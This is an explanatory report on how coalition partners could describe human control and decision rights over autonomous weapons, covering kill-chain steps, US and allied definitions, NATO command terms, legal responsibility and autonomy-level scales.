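# Standards for describing human control and decision rights over autonomous weapons in coalition operations

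## The basic terms: autonomous weapons, coalitions and standards

Standards for describing human control over autonomous weapons are shared terms, procedures and data formats that let states fighting together tell one another which parts of an attack a machine carries out, which parts people decide, and who those people are. An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. A coalition is a group of states that conduct a military operation together, within a standing alliance such as NATO or under an arrangement made for one conflict. In a coalition operation, the radar may belong to one state, the missile to a second and the officer in charge to a third, and the three states may have different rules on what a machine may do.

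The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress updated in March 2026, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for a definition, ahead of a November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they discuss the subject in Geneva. These elements are still some way short of a definition that a commander could put into an order.

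### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of tasks, which soldiers often call the kill chain. Armed forces count and name the links differently, but seven steps cover most attacks:

- Find: a sensor or a person detects that something is there.
- Identify: a person or a computer works out what it is, for example a bomber and not an airliner.
- Track: a sensor keeps its position and movement up to date.
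- Select: a person or a machine picks this object, out of all those in view, as the one to attack.
- Decide: a person approves or refuses the attack, or a machine proceeds under rules that people set beforehand.
- Fire: the weapon leaves the launcher and travels to the target, with or without guidance on the way.
- Assess: someone establishes what the shot did and whether another is necessary.

A machine can perform some of these steps and not others. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, and they consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Their civilian example is the self-driving car, which steers itself to a destination a person chose. The useful unit is therefore the autonomous function, which is one task within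 a system, such as navigating or selecting a target, that the machine performs without human input at that moment.

Their account of a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range shows how far the division can go. Radar finds and tracks the other aircraft, and a computer proposes an identity. The pilot has no picture of the aircraft and judges whether an attack is appropriate from data such as its altitude, airspeed and reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on their own seeker there and home in on whatever matches their settings, and the pilot cannot call them back. Although machines have carried out most of the steps, the pilot has still selected the target and decided on the attack, provided that he or she launched the missile so that only the intended aircraft are in front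 of the seeker when it switches on.

Selection is the most important step for the definitions below, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or software performed it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that onboard artificial intelligence had then selected the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. The software selected the target if the operators had sent the drone to hit whatever looked suitable in the area, but it did little more than refine the aim if they had already chosen the station as their target. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer and image-recognition software from the wreckage, but these are evidence of what the drone could do and not much evidence of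 what its operators had chosen beforehand.

### Three classes of weapon in the American directive

Much of the debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists usually call Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update. The definitions below come from the January 2023 text.

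A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may find, identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition in its final approach. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

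The German *Zaunkönig* torpedo of the Second World War is an early weapon of this kind. Scharre and Horowitz describe how a submarine crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to pick up the noise of the propeller and steered towards it. The homing device corrected the aim at a ship the crew had already chosen. The Department of Defense puts today's "fire and forget" missiles in the same class, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker meets only the selected targets.

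An autonomous weapon system can select targets as well as engage them. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches a wide area for enemy radar emissions and dives into a radar when it finds one. The people who launch a Harpy know the area and the class of target, but not which radar it will destroy. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in the online law and policy journal Just Security, calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz knew of no other operational weapon that loitered in this way. There are probably more now. The Just Security commentary cites the V2U, a 2025 Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as able to choose and attack targets without a radio link.

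An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets without further input, but it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot, the American land-based air and missile defence system, has a mode of this kind. People set the rules in advance, the system engages incoming threats that meet them, and the crew watches and can halt it. The mode exists because a barrage of missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot. That speed also limits supervision. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be unable to prevent a first wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the next one. They counted at least 30 states that had fielded or were developing such defences in 2015. Twelve of the states on their list belong to NATO, so these systems are common in allied arsenals.

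Three features of these definitions cause trouble when two states try to use them together. The first is that the classes overlap. In the directive's glossary, every operator-supervised system is also an autonomous one, while the Congressional Research Service contrasts the two. So an ally who hears only that a battery is "autonomous" cannot tell whether anyone can stop it.

The definitions also rest on different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if its owner *intends* it to engage only what an operator has selected. The same weapon can therefore change class depending on its orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its American maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator who supervises and may intervene. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on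 whether to engage each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. In a harder case from the same commentary, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether drones that now search for individual tanks are still attacking the group that a person selected.

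It can also be unclear where a weapon system ends. Scharre and Horowitz include the munition, launcher, sensor, targeting process and communication links, even when these sit on several platforms. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines or cyberspace capabilities. Suppose that one state's unarmed drone identifies a vehicle as hostile without human input and another state's launcher fires on that report. The drone falls outside the directive if officials assess it alone, but it is part of a weapon if they assess the whole kill chain. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would make the drone part of that system.

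Many writers use shorter terms based on a decision loop. With a human *in the loop*, the machine engages only specific targets a person has chosen. With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and engages targets without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine selects and engages targets and no person can monitor it and intervene. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons respectively. The terms are not agreed legal categories, and critics have objected to using them to rank systems.

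### How states share command in a coalition

A state that sends forces to a coalition keeps *full command* of them. Full command is the authority to give a force every kind of order, on administration and discipline as well as combat. It exists only within a state's own services, so no coalition commander holds it over another state's troops. The state lends the commander a limited set of powers, which NATO doctrine divides into named grades.

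*Operational control* is the authority to direct the forces to accomplish specific missions or tasks, which the lending state usually limits by function, time or place. The holder may deploy the units for that purpose, but may not split a unit and employ its parts separately, and does not take over its administration or supply. *Tactical control* is the narrower authority to direct, in detail and usually locally, the movements and manoeuvres that an assigned task requires.

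A state might lend an air-defence battery for six months to protect air bases in one region. A coalition commander with operational control can assign the battery to one of those bases and later move it to another. An officer with tactical control can order it from one side of the runway to the other. Neither can detach the battery's radar for use elsewhere or discipline its crew. Neither power necessarily includes engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire on a target. States call the formal handover a transfer of authority, and there is a section on it in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the alliance's main text on how to run an operation.

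Two further instruments limit what the forces may do once they are under the coalition commander. Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom units may use force. NATO's common policy document on them is MC 0362/2. National caveats are restrictions that a single state places on the use of its own forces within the coalition. The state in the example could lend its battery on the condition that the crew never switches it to automatic engagement, while a neighbouring state lends an identical battery with no such condition. The caveat then rules out automatic engagement for one of the two batteries, and the coalition commander needs a reliable way to tell which one.

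### Standards for words, procedures and data

A military standard is a document that sets out one way of doing or describing something so that different forces can work together. NATO members usually agree to apply a common standard through a standardization agreement, or STANAG. The standard and the agreement can be separate documents. For example, member states approved *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2017), and STANAG 2490 records their agreement to use it. On the doctrine's web page, last updated in January 2026, the British government also recommends it as a framework for coalitions with non-NATO states.

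Standards can define terms, procedures or data formats. NATO maintains an official terminology database, NATOTerm, so that a term has one meaning for all members. Doctrine publications standardize procedures, meaning who does what and in which order. Data standards set the format in which one machine passes information to another. They cover, for example, the messages on tactical data links, the digital networks over which ships, aircraft and ground units share what their sensors detect.

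The response to a single aircraft on an air-defence screen depends on standards for words, procedures and data. The standard for words defines "hostile". The standard for procedures sets out who may apply that label to an aircraft and what the crews who see it may do next. The standard for data specifies how the label is sent from one state's radar to another state's launcher, so that "hostile" on the first screen does not become "unknown" on the second. A fault in any of the three can undo the other two. If two states define "hostile" differently, for example, even a perfect data link will not prevent a misunderstanding.

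The same holds for the battery that its crew can switch to automatic engagement. The coalition partners would need a term for that mode that they all understand the same way, a procedure that names who may order the switch, and a message field that shows which mode the battery is currently in. The question is whether states that fight together can use the same words to describe how much control people keep over a weapon and who among them holds it.

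## Why partners with different national rules need the same words

The case for a shared vocabulary rests on four premises:

1. Partners in a coalition follow different rules on what a machine may engage without a person's approval.
2. In a combined operation, one state's data, orders or weapons become part of another state's attack.
3. A state therefore has to know how much control people keep over that attack before it contributes.
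4. The terms that states use at home do not tell a partner this.

If all four claims are true, the partners need common terms. Someone who rejects any one of them can reasonably conclude that the existing arrangements are good enough.

### An invented coalition with three sets of rules

Suppose that three states defend a port against attack drones and against small boats full of explosives. Their rules are simpler than real ones:

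- State A allows supervised automatic fire. Its crews set the criteria beforehand, watch the system select and engage targets, and can halt it.
- State B requires a person to approve each target before any weapon fires.
- State C allows automatic fire at uncrewed objects only. If people may be aboard, a person has to decide.

State A chose its rule to save time. Forty drones flying at 50 metres a second cover the last six kilometres to the port in two minutes. An officer who needs ten seconds to check and approve each target can handle twelve of them in that time. State B accepts that limit, or pays for more officers and launchers, because its government wants a person to approve every shot.

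One night State B's coastal radar picks up a small, fast boat heading for the harbour mouth. The coalition's data link passes the track to State A's missile battery, which is in automatic mode and fires. The battery's crew could have stopped it but saw no reason to. Nobody knows yet whether anyone was aboard the boat. State A has followed its own rule. State B's radar has supplied a target that no person approved, although State B fired no weapon. An officer from State C commands the port's defences, and State C's government would have wanted someone to find out first whether the boat had a crew.

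### How far national rules differ

American policy is the most detailed, and in 2026 it was also the most unsettled. The January 2023 directive bans no class of weapon outright, but it requires senior officials to review some weapons. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this standard obliges the people who authorize and operate a weapon to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but does not oblige an operator to control the weapon constantly.

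In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum does not define an autonomous weapon, but it requires every AI system in national security to have "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor the system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. State A's supervised automatic fire would meet that definition, so the definition requires less than State B's rule. The memorandum mentions allies once, in an instruction to the State Department to plan how to share American findings about foreign AI with them.

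The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no public report of a reissued directive had appeared by 4 December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists what officials have promised for a new headquarters that is to bring together the American services' drone programmes by October 2027, and a new directive is not among those promises. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text still applies.

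In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure the services use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the report in June. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions at present and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also contains warnings against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing current practice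 and the passages on autonomous systems concern the future, but an ally planning an exercise for 2028 would not know which to rely on.

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, warned the US defence secretary in a letter of 12 June that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire against partner forces and harm to civilians in countries that host American troops. After such an incident, the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly over an ally's territory, and he thought this gave adversaries a motive to provoke one by manipulating a weapon. He asked whether, and how regularly, the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory.

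Britain's policy dates from 2022. The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials were considering whether to relax the requirement for people to choose targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, adds that Carns saw no contradiction between this view and official policy. The Financial Times report therefore shows a debate within the British government, not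 a change to its published rule. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are having the same debate.

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones, to which commanders may assign tasks such as identification and engagement within limits of time, place and circumstance. Germany's governing parties opposed autonomous weapon systems "that defy human control" in their 2018 coalition agreement and called for a worldwide ban (Azzano, Boria and colleagues, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*). In Geneva in 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that work completely outside human control and regulating the rest. Australia, in a 2019 paper for the same talks, described control as a set of measures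 applied throughout a weapon's life, from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement.

The prohibitions are fairly similar. Britain, France and Germany all reject a weapon that has escaped human control altogether, and the United States, which has no such ban, requires human judgment over every use of force. None of these clauses would stop State A from using its battery. The clauses on what people must do differ more. The American and British standards vary with the situation. The French committee would, within limits, let commanders assign the engagement itself to a machine. In the Australian account, much of the control takes place months or years before anyone fires. State B's rule of one person and one approval for each target is stricter than any of these published texts, but a government can impose such a rule through its rules of engagement, which it normally keeps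 secret.

A sceptic could argue that if a shot is lawful, a partner should not care whether an officer or a computer picked the target, because all these states accept the same law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. The argument has some merit, since every serious coalition trains its officers in this law, and it settles many cases without reference to autonomy. Automatic air defence is also common ground. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use it, including Britain, which has the Phalanx gun on its warships.

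But the law of war is a minimum, and it mostly doesn't specify how a force should divide work between people and machines. A, B and C could all obey it and still differ over the boat. States that agree on the legal principles also disagree about whether machines can apply them. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) find a consensus that states may deploy autonomous weapons only if these respect necessity, proportionality and distinction. They describe the open problem as whether, and how far, such systems can comply. A government that doubts they can will insist on a person at the point of decision, even if a more confident partner does not.

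### Why partners cannot simply keep to their own sectors

Commanders have long dealt with forces that cannot easily work together by giving each its own area. State A would take the harbour mouth, State B the airfield and State C the northern approaches. Each would fire only its own weapons on its own data, so no strike would fall under more than one state's rules. This still works for many operations, and the technology that would end the practice is immature. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, concedes in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) that the seamless connection of any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon remains more a guiding vision than a reality.

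Separation has disadvantages, however. If State B's radar stands ten kilometres further up the coast, it detects the drones 200 seconds before they reach the edge of A's own coverage. A commander who refuses B's data to keep the rules apart loses this extra time, which is longer than the two minutes A would otherwise have to fight the drones. Two separate defences may also fire at the same drone and miss the next one. RUSI lists redundant strikes among the reasons for allies to align their targeting policies and procedures.

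Governments are also spending money to remove the separation. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its forces, and RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) lists interoperability with NATO among the expected gains. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the British prime minister announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy on 22 September, partly to increase military interoperability. A month earlier he had signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The sector map cannot show this kind of contribution, because one state's data can shape another's weapon long before the two forces meet.

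Sometimes the partners share the weapon. France and Germany conceived the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a network of crewed fighters and drones for both air forces. In an undated paper on what the ethics of military AI would mean for the system's design, Azzano and colleagues, all engineers at Airbus, concluded that designers must build in human control at its main points, "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop". They also concluded that users need to adjust the limits in space and time to the mission and the rules of engagement in force. In the port example, a human in the loop corresponds to State B's rule and a human on the loop to State A's. An aircraft that two air forces fly under different rules would need both settings, and each air force would need to know which one the other was using.

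Dividing partners by geography fails more simply when a weapon crosses a border. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. The accident is little evidence about autonomy unless investigators can establish what guided the drones, but it shows that a neighbour can suffer the effects of a weapon it never agreed to. Gallego's questions about bases and overflight concern this same risk. A state that only lends an airfield has no sector and takes no part in the shooting, but its citizens live under the flight path.

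### What a state has to know before it contributes

The legal argument usually starts from Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, completed in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state in an internationally wrongful act is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice found in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds all states.

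The article covers less of the port case than many people assume. If State A's battery hit a boat full of explosives, A did nothing unlawful, because automatic fire is not in itself a violation. There is then no wrongful act for which State B could share responsibility, even though B's own policy forbade such a shot. If the battery instead sank a ferry because its targeting criteria did not separate ferries from attack boats, A may have broken its duty to distinguish civilians from military targets or its duty to take precautions. B's position would then depend on whether it knew only that the battery was in automatic mode or also knew that the criteria were too crude for a harbour with ferry traffic. Under the Commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, though lawyers dispute how strictly to read this requirement.

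Because Article 16 requires knowledge, a state that never asks how its partner's battery works may be safer under it than a state that asks and then sends the data anyway. Some lawyers respond that deliberate ignorance should count as knowledge. Others cite common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "ensure respect" for the conventions, although governments disagree on how far this obliges them to monitor their partners. Article 16 alone is therefore weak support for the claim that a state must ask. The better reason to ask is domestic politics. If B's government has told its parliament that a person approves every target, it cannot keep that promise for the shots its radar makes possible unless it knows what A's battery is doing.

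There is a closer precedent for fighting beside a state that uses a weapon one has renounced. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, and it also forbids its members to assist anyone in using them. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia joined it and the United States did not, so the negotiators had to settle what a member may do in a joint operation with a non-member. They did this in Article 21:

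- Members must tell non-members with whom they cooperate about their own obligations, and must make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.
- Members and their personnel may take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions.
- Members may still not use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapon themselves. Nor may they expressly request its use where the choice of munition lies exclusively with them.

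Under this arrangement, a British officer may serve in an American-led headquarters without breaking the convention each time an American aircraft takes off with cluster bombs. But the officer may not ask for cluster bombs when Britain alone chooses the munition. The limits on help that falls between these two cases, such as refuelling the aircraft, are disputed. Campaigners argue that the ban on assistance still applies even though joint operations are permitted.

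A similar clause could let State B stay in the port's defence while State A keeps its automatic mode, but it would be harder to apply. A cluster bomb has a designation that appears on a loading list, and an officer can see whether one is on the aircraft. Automatic fire is a setting, so the same launcher and missile can work under A's rule at midnight and B's at one o'clock. An officer who may not "request automatic fire" needs a definition of automatic fire and a way to learn which setting the battery has.

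National caveats do not remove the need for shared words, though coalition commanders would argue that they do. State B can forbid its crews to fire its own weapons without approval, and its partners can respect that rule without a theory of autonomy. But the weapon in the boat case was A's, so a caveat on B's crews did not cover it. State B could also release its tracks only for attacks that a person approves, but that condition would depend on what "approves" means. The officer who switched A's battery to automatic at dusk had, in one sense, approved everything that it would shoot at that night. State B means something else, and its caveat fails unless A's officers understand the word as B does.

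Caveats also work best when there is time to call a capital, or when a national representative can veto a target before the attack. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI can obstruct both a coalition's operations and its decision-making. Allies adopt the technology at different rates and are reluctant to share the data it needs, so their systems may not work together. Faster operations leave governments less time to consult one another. Rivals can also use AI to spread false information and divide the allies. The article discusses possible future effects and does not measure how often they occur. At the port, the two minutes between detection and impact leave no time for consultation, so the partners have to agree on what a caveat means before the operation begins.

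### Why national terms do not carry this information

State B can't learn what it needs just by reading State A's published policy, because official terms don't have roughly the same meaning everywhere. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve definitions of autonomous weapons that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020, and found that the definitions focused on different features. The differences are easiest to see with the radar-hunting Harpy and with the Patriot in its automatic mode, which the crew can halt. The table compares the current American definition with five from the collection. The answers follow from a literal reading of each text and are not official classifications.

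| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Harpy | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | It can select and engage targets without further input from an operator | Arguably yes | Yes, in the operator-supervised class |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets by preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes, if the crew cannot recall it | No |
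| France, 2016 | It has no human supervision and no link at all to the chain of command | No | No |
| Germany, 2020 | It completely excludes people from decisions about its employment | No | No |
| Britain, 2018 | It understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | No | No |
| NATO, undated | It decides and acts towards goals as the situation changes, in a way that may be unpredictable | Probably not | Probably not |

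France added to its 2016 definition that such weapons "do not currently exist". The Harpy had then been in service for about two decades, so France cannot have meant to include it. NATO has a separate term, "automated system", for a machine that follows predetermined rules to a predictable result, and the Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that term. An American officer could therefore call a Patriot battery autonomous while a colleague using NATO's glossary called it automated, and both would be correct. NATO also defines an autonomous system as one that "decides", whereas Israel told other governments in 2018 that people should never regard such weapons as deciding anything.

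Some of these texts are out of date, and Britain's rule of 2022 no longer depends on whether a machine can understand intent. The newer phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", has a different weakness, which is that it does not specify what the human does. It fits State B's rule, under which a person approves each target, but it also fits State A's if the context is a barrage of drones. Carns could therefore call for the option to remove the human and see no conflict with official policy. A partner who reads the phrase cannot tell whether anyone will look at the target before a British launcher fires.

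Careful writers run into the same trouble, as the drone strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia shows. Cole and Wilkinson, who like Outlook India draw on the New York Times, call the drone fully autonomous and describe the attack as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Their account gives no indication that operators had first directed the drone towards the station. The two accounts may differ only over which step counts as involvement, but a coalition's investigators would need to know which step each partner meant.

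Diplomats have good reasons to leave such terms vague. The American government told other states in 2016 that it had deliberately kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A rule strict enough for a drone over a city would be unworkable for a ship's gun with four seconds to stop a missile. Vague words also let governments with different practices sign the same declaration and keep talking. Governments that have to define a term tend to push for a definition that doesn't restrict their own weapons, as the UN's disarmament research institute warned in a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote. Within a coalition, vagueness may even allow a cautious government to take part. State B's ministers can tell their parliament that all the partners respect human control, a phrase that each partner reads in its own way, but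 a blunt description of State A's battery might force them to withdraw.

These arguments are strong against shared rules but weaker against shared descriptions. States A, B and C do not have to agree on how much human control is right in order to record that A's battery is firing automatically at boats, that its crew can stop it, and which officer ordered the mode. Governments can leave terms undefined in a declaration and still define them for messages between command posts. The two kinds of text are not entirely separate, because a state that reports a mode as "autonomous" to its allies will eventually see the word in a newspaper, which gives it a reason to prefer softer labels. State B's ministers would also lose their convenient ignorance, but they would lose it anyway after the first accident, and Gallego's letter suggests that an angry host government would then close its bases or airspace.

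Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because an enemy could exploit a state's rule after learning it. An enemy who knew State C's rule would put one sailor on every explosive boat, so that C's weapons had to wait for a person to decide. One who knew State B's rule would send more drones at once than B's officers could approve. The Pentagon already shares little of this kind of information. Its April targeting doctrine is unclassified but not public, and the latest edition available to outsiders dates from 2018. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about which weapons it has reviewed under the directive. Trust between close allies is also limited. Cole and Wilkinson report that British officials worry about an American "kill switch" in the technology they buy, and that some policymakers consider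 the United States an unreliable ally.

Partners can limit what they reveal. Coalitions already pass classified rules of engagement to the people who need them, and they can share descriptions of human control the same way. State B needs to know whether State A's battery is in automatic mode, which classes of target that mode covers, and who can stop it. It does not need the software, the image library or the exact thresholds. Some facts are harder to share safely. A partner can use the number of seconds in which a crew can still halt a shot to judge how effective the crew's supervision is, but an enemy could use the same figure to work out how fast an attack has to be. State A might give B a rough range, or show the figure only to a few cleared officers.

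## Scales that rank systems by level of autonomy

State A could describe the battery at the port to its partners most briefly by giving a level of autonomy, a number that fits into a data message or a few seconds of radio traffic. The number is a rank on a scale that orders systems or functions by how much a machine does without people. Engineers have written many such scales, and they do not all measure the same thing. An officer who hears "level 6" needs to know which scale the sender used and which of the battery's tasks the number describes.

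### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors under the sea, and what part a computer could play in jobs such as finding and recovering an object. Later authors have reworded their ten levels. In a common modern version they are:

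1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer cuts the list down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
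9. The computer acts and tells the person only if its program judges that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale ranks systems by who makes a decision and what the person is told about it. It does not measure how capable the computer is or how hard the job is.

For weapons, the critical step is from level 5 to level 6. At both levels the computer has chosen an action and a person can prevent it. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the weapon holds its fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6.

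An officer at level 5 has time to approve only twelve shots against the forty drones at the port. At level 6, a fast enough battery fires at all forty, but nobody has checked 28 of the targets. State B's rule allows at most level 5, while State A's rule allows level 6.

The ten levels do not specify how long the veto period lasts. If the crew has four seconds to object but needs ten to check, a battery nominally at level 6 is in practice at level 7. The levels also describe single decisions, whereas an air-defence crew faces a stream of them. If a Patriot crew is too late to stop the first missile but could stop the second, the first shot was at level 7 and the second at level 6, although nobody changed a setting.

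Papers that reword the scale differ on level 10. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes it as full control by a computer that ignores the operator. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), which uses the scale to classify programmers' tools, the computer at level 10 acts if it decides that it should and may still inform the person. The two versions match on levels 5 and 6, which matter most for weapons, but allies would have to agree on one text to use the scale in orders.

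### Scales for drones and other unmanned vehicles

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory made a chart for rating the autonomy of drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the laboratory's work on autonomy metrics to 2002. In Atyabi and colleagues' summary of the chart, level 0 is a radio-controlled aircraft, and each level adds abilities to the one below. At level 1 the drone carries out a pre-planned mission by itself, and at level 2 it can switch between several prepared plans as the situation changes. Levels 3 to 5 add the ability to cope with faults and unexpected events, and levels 6 to 9 add coordination and cooperation among several drones.

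Clough distinguished autonomy from intelligence, describing bacteria as stupid but quite autonomous and his three-year-old daughter as very smart but mostly not autonomous. His chart measures a drone's ability to do its job without moment-to-moment supervision, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures something closer to permission. A drone could reach level 8 on Clough's chart because it can replan its route and cooperate with others, yet still be under orders to ask a person before every shot.

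The radar-hunting Harpy ranks near the bottom of Clough's scale and near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's, and both ranks are correct. On Clough's scale it belongs at level 1 because its search and dive are a pre-planned mission, though a generous rater could count the dive as a second plan and put it at level 2. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the choice of which radar to attack is at level 7 or higher because the machine makes it without asking anyone. A partner who heard "level 1" and assumed it referred to Sheridan and Verplank's scale would think that a person was doing everything.

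ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, came out of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in the mid-2000s. Its designers thought that a system's independence means little without knowing what it is doing and where. They therefore rated systems on three axes:

- mission complexity, or how hard the job is;
- environmental difficulty, for example terrain, weather and obstacles;
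- independence from people, or how little help the system needs.

*Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes ALFUS as more detailed and systematic than the general scales. It labels the third ALFUS axis "human interface", as the framework's 2005 version did.

The three axes are more informative than one number only if users keep them separate. Suppose an office scores each axis out of ten and averages the results. A radar-hunting munition might get 3 for its mission, 2 for clear skies and 9 for independence, while a remotely piloted drone in a crowded city might get 8, 5 and 1. Both average 4.7. These scores are invented, but any averaging can give very different systems the same score. State B could not tell from the average whether a person approves the attack, which is the one fact it needs.

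Companies that advise NATO through its Industrial Advisory Group used a shorter scale in studies of drones in the 2000s. It has four levels, which depend on the origin of the machine's behaviour:

1. An operator controls the system remotely.
2. The system is automated and follows fixed, built-in functions.
3. The system is autonomous and pursues goals under a fixed set of rules.
4. The system is autonomous and can learn, which means that it can change its own rules within limits that people have set.

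This scale suits engineers who test systems, because software that changes its own rules is much harder to certify than software that does not. It is less useful to an ally, since none of its levels requires the machine to get a person's approval. State A's battery is probably at level 2 whether its crew approves every shot or only watches, because the switch between the two modes is a built-in function.

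### Driving levels as a model for weapons

The most familiar scale outside the armed forces is the one the engineering body SAE International publishes for cars. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4 the driver never has to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

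Some authors apply these levels to military systems. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, uses the SAE levels to illustrate a method that he thinks armed forces could use to recognise autonomous systems. Two ideas behind the driving levels do help with weapons. A level 4 system operates only under stated conditions, as a missile battery's automatic mode should, and levels 3 and 4 differ in who has to deal with a failure.

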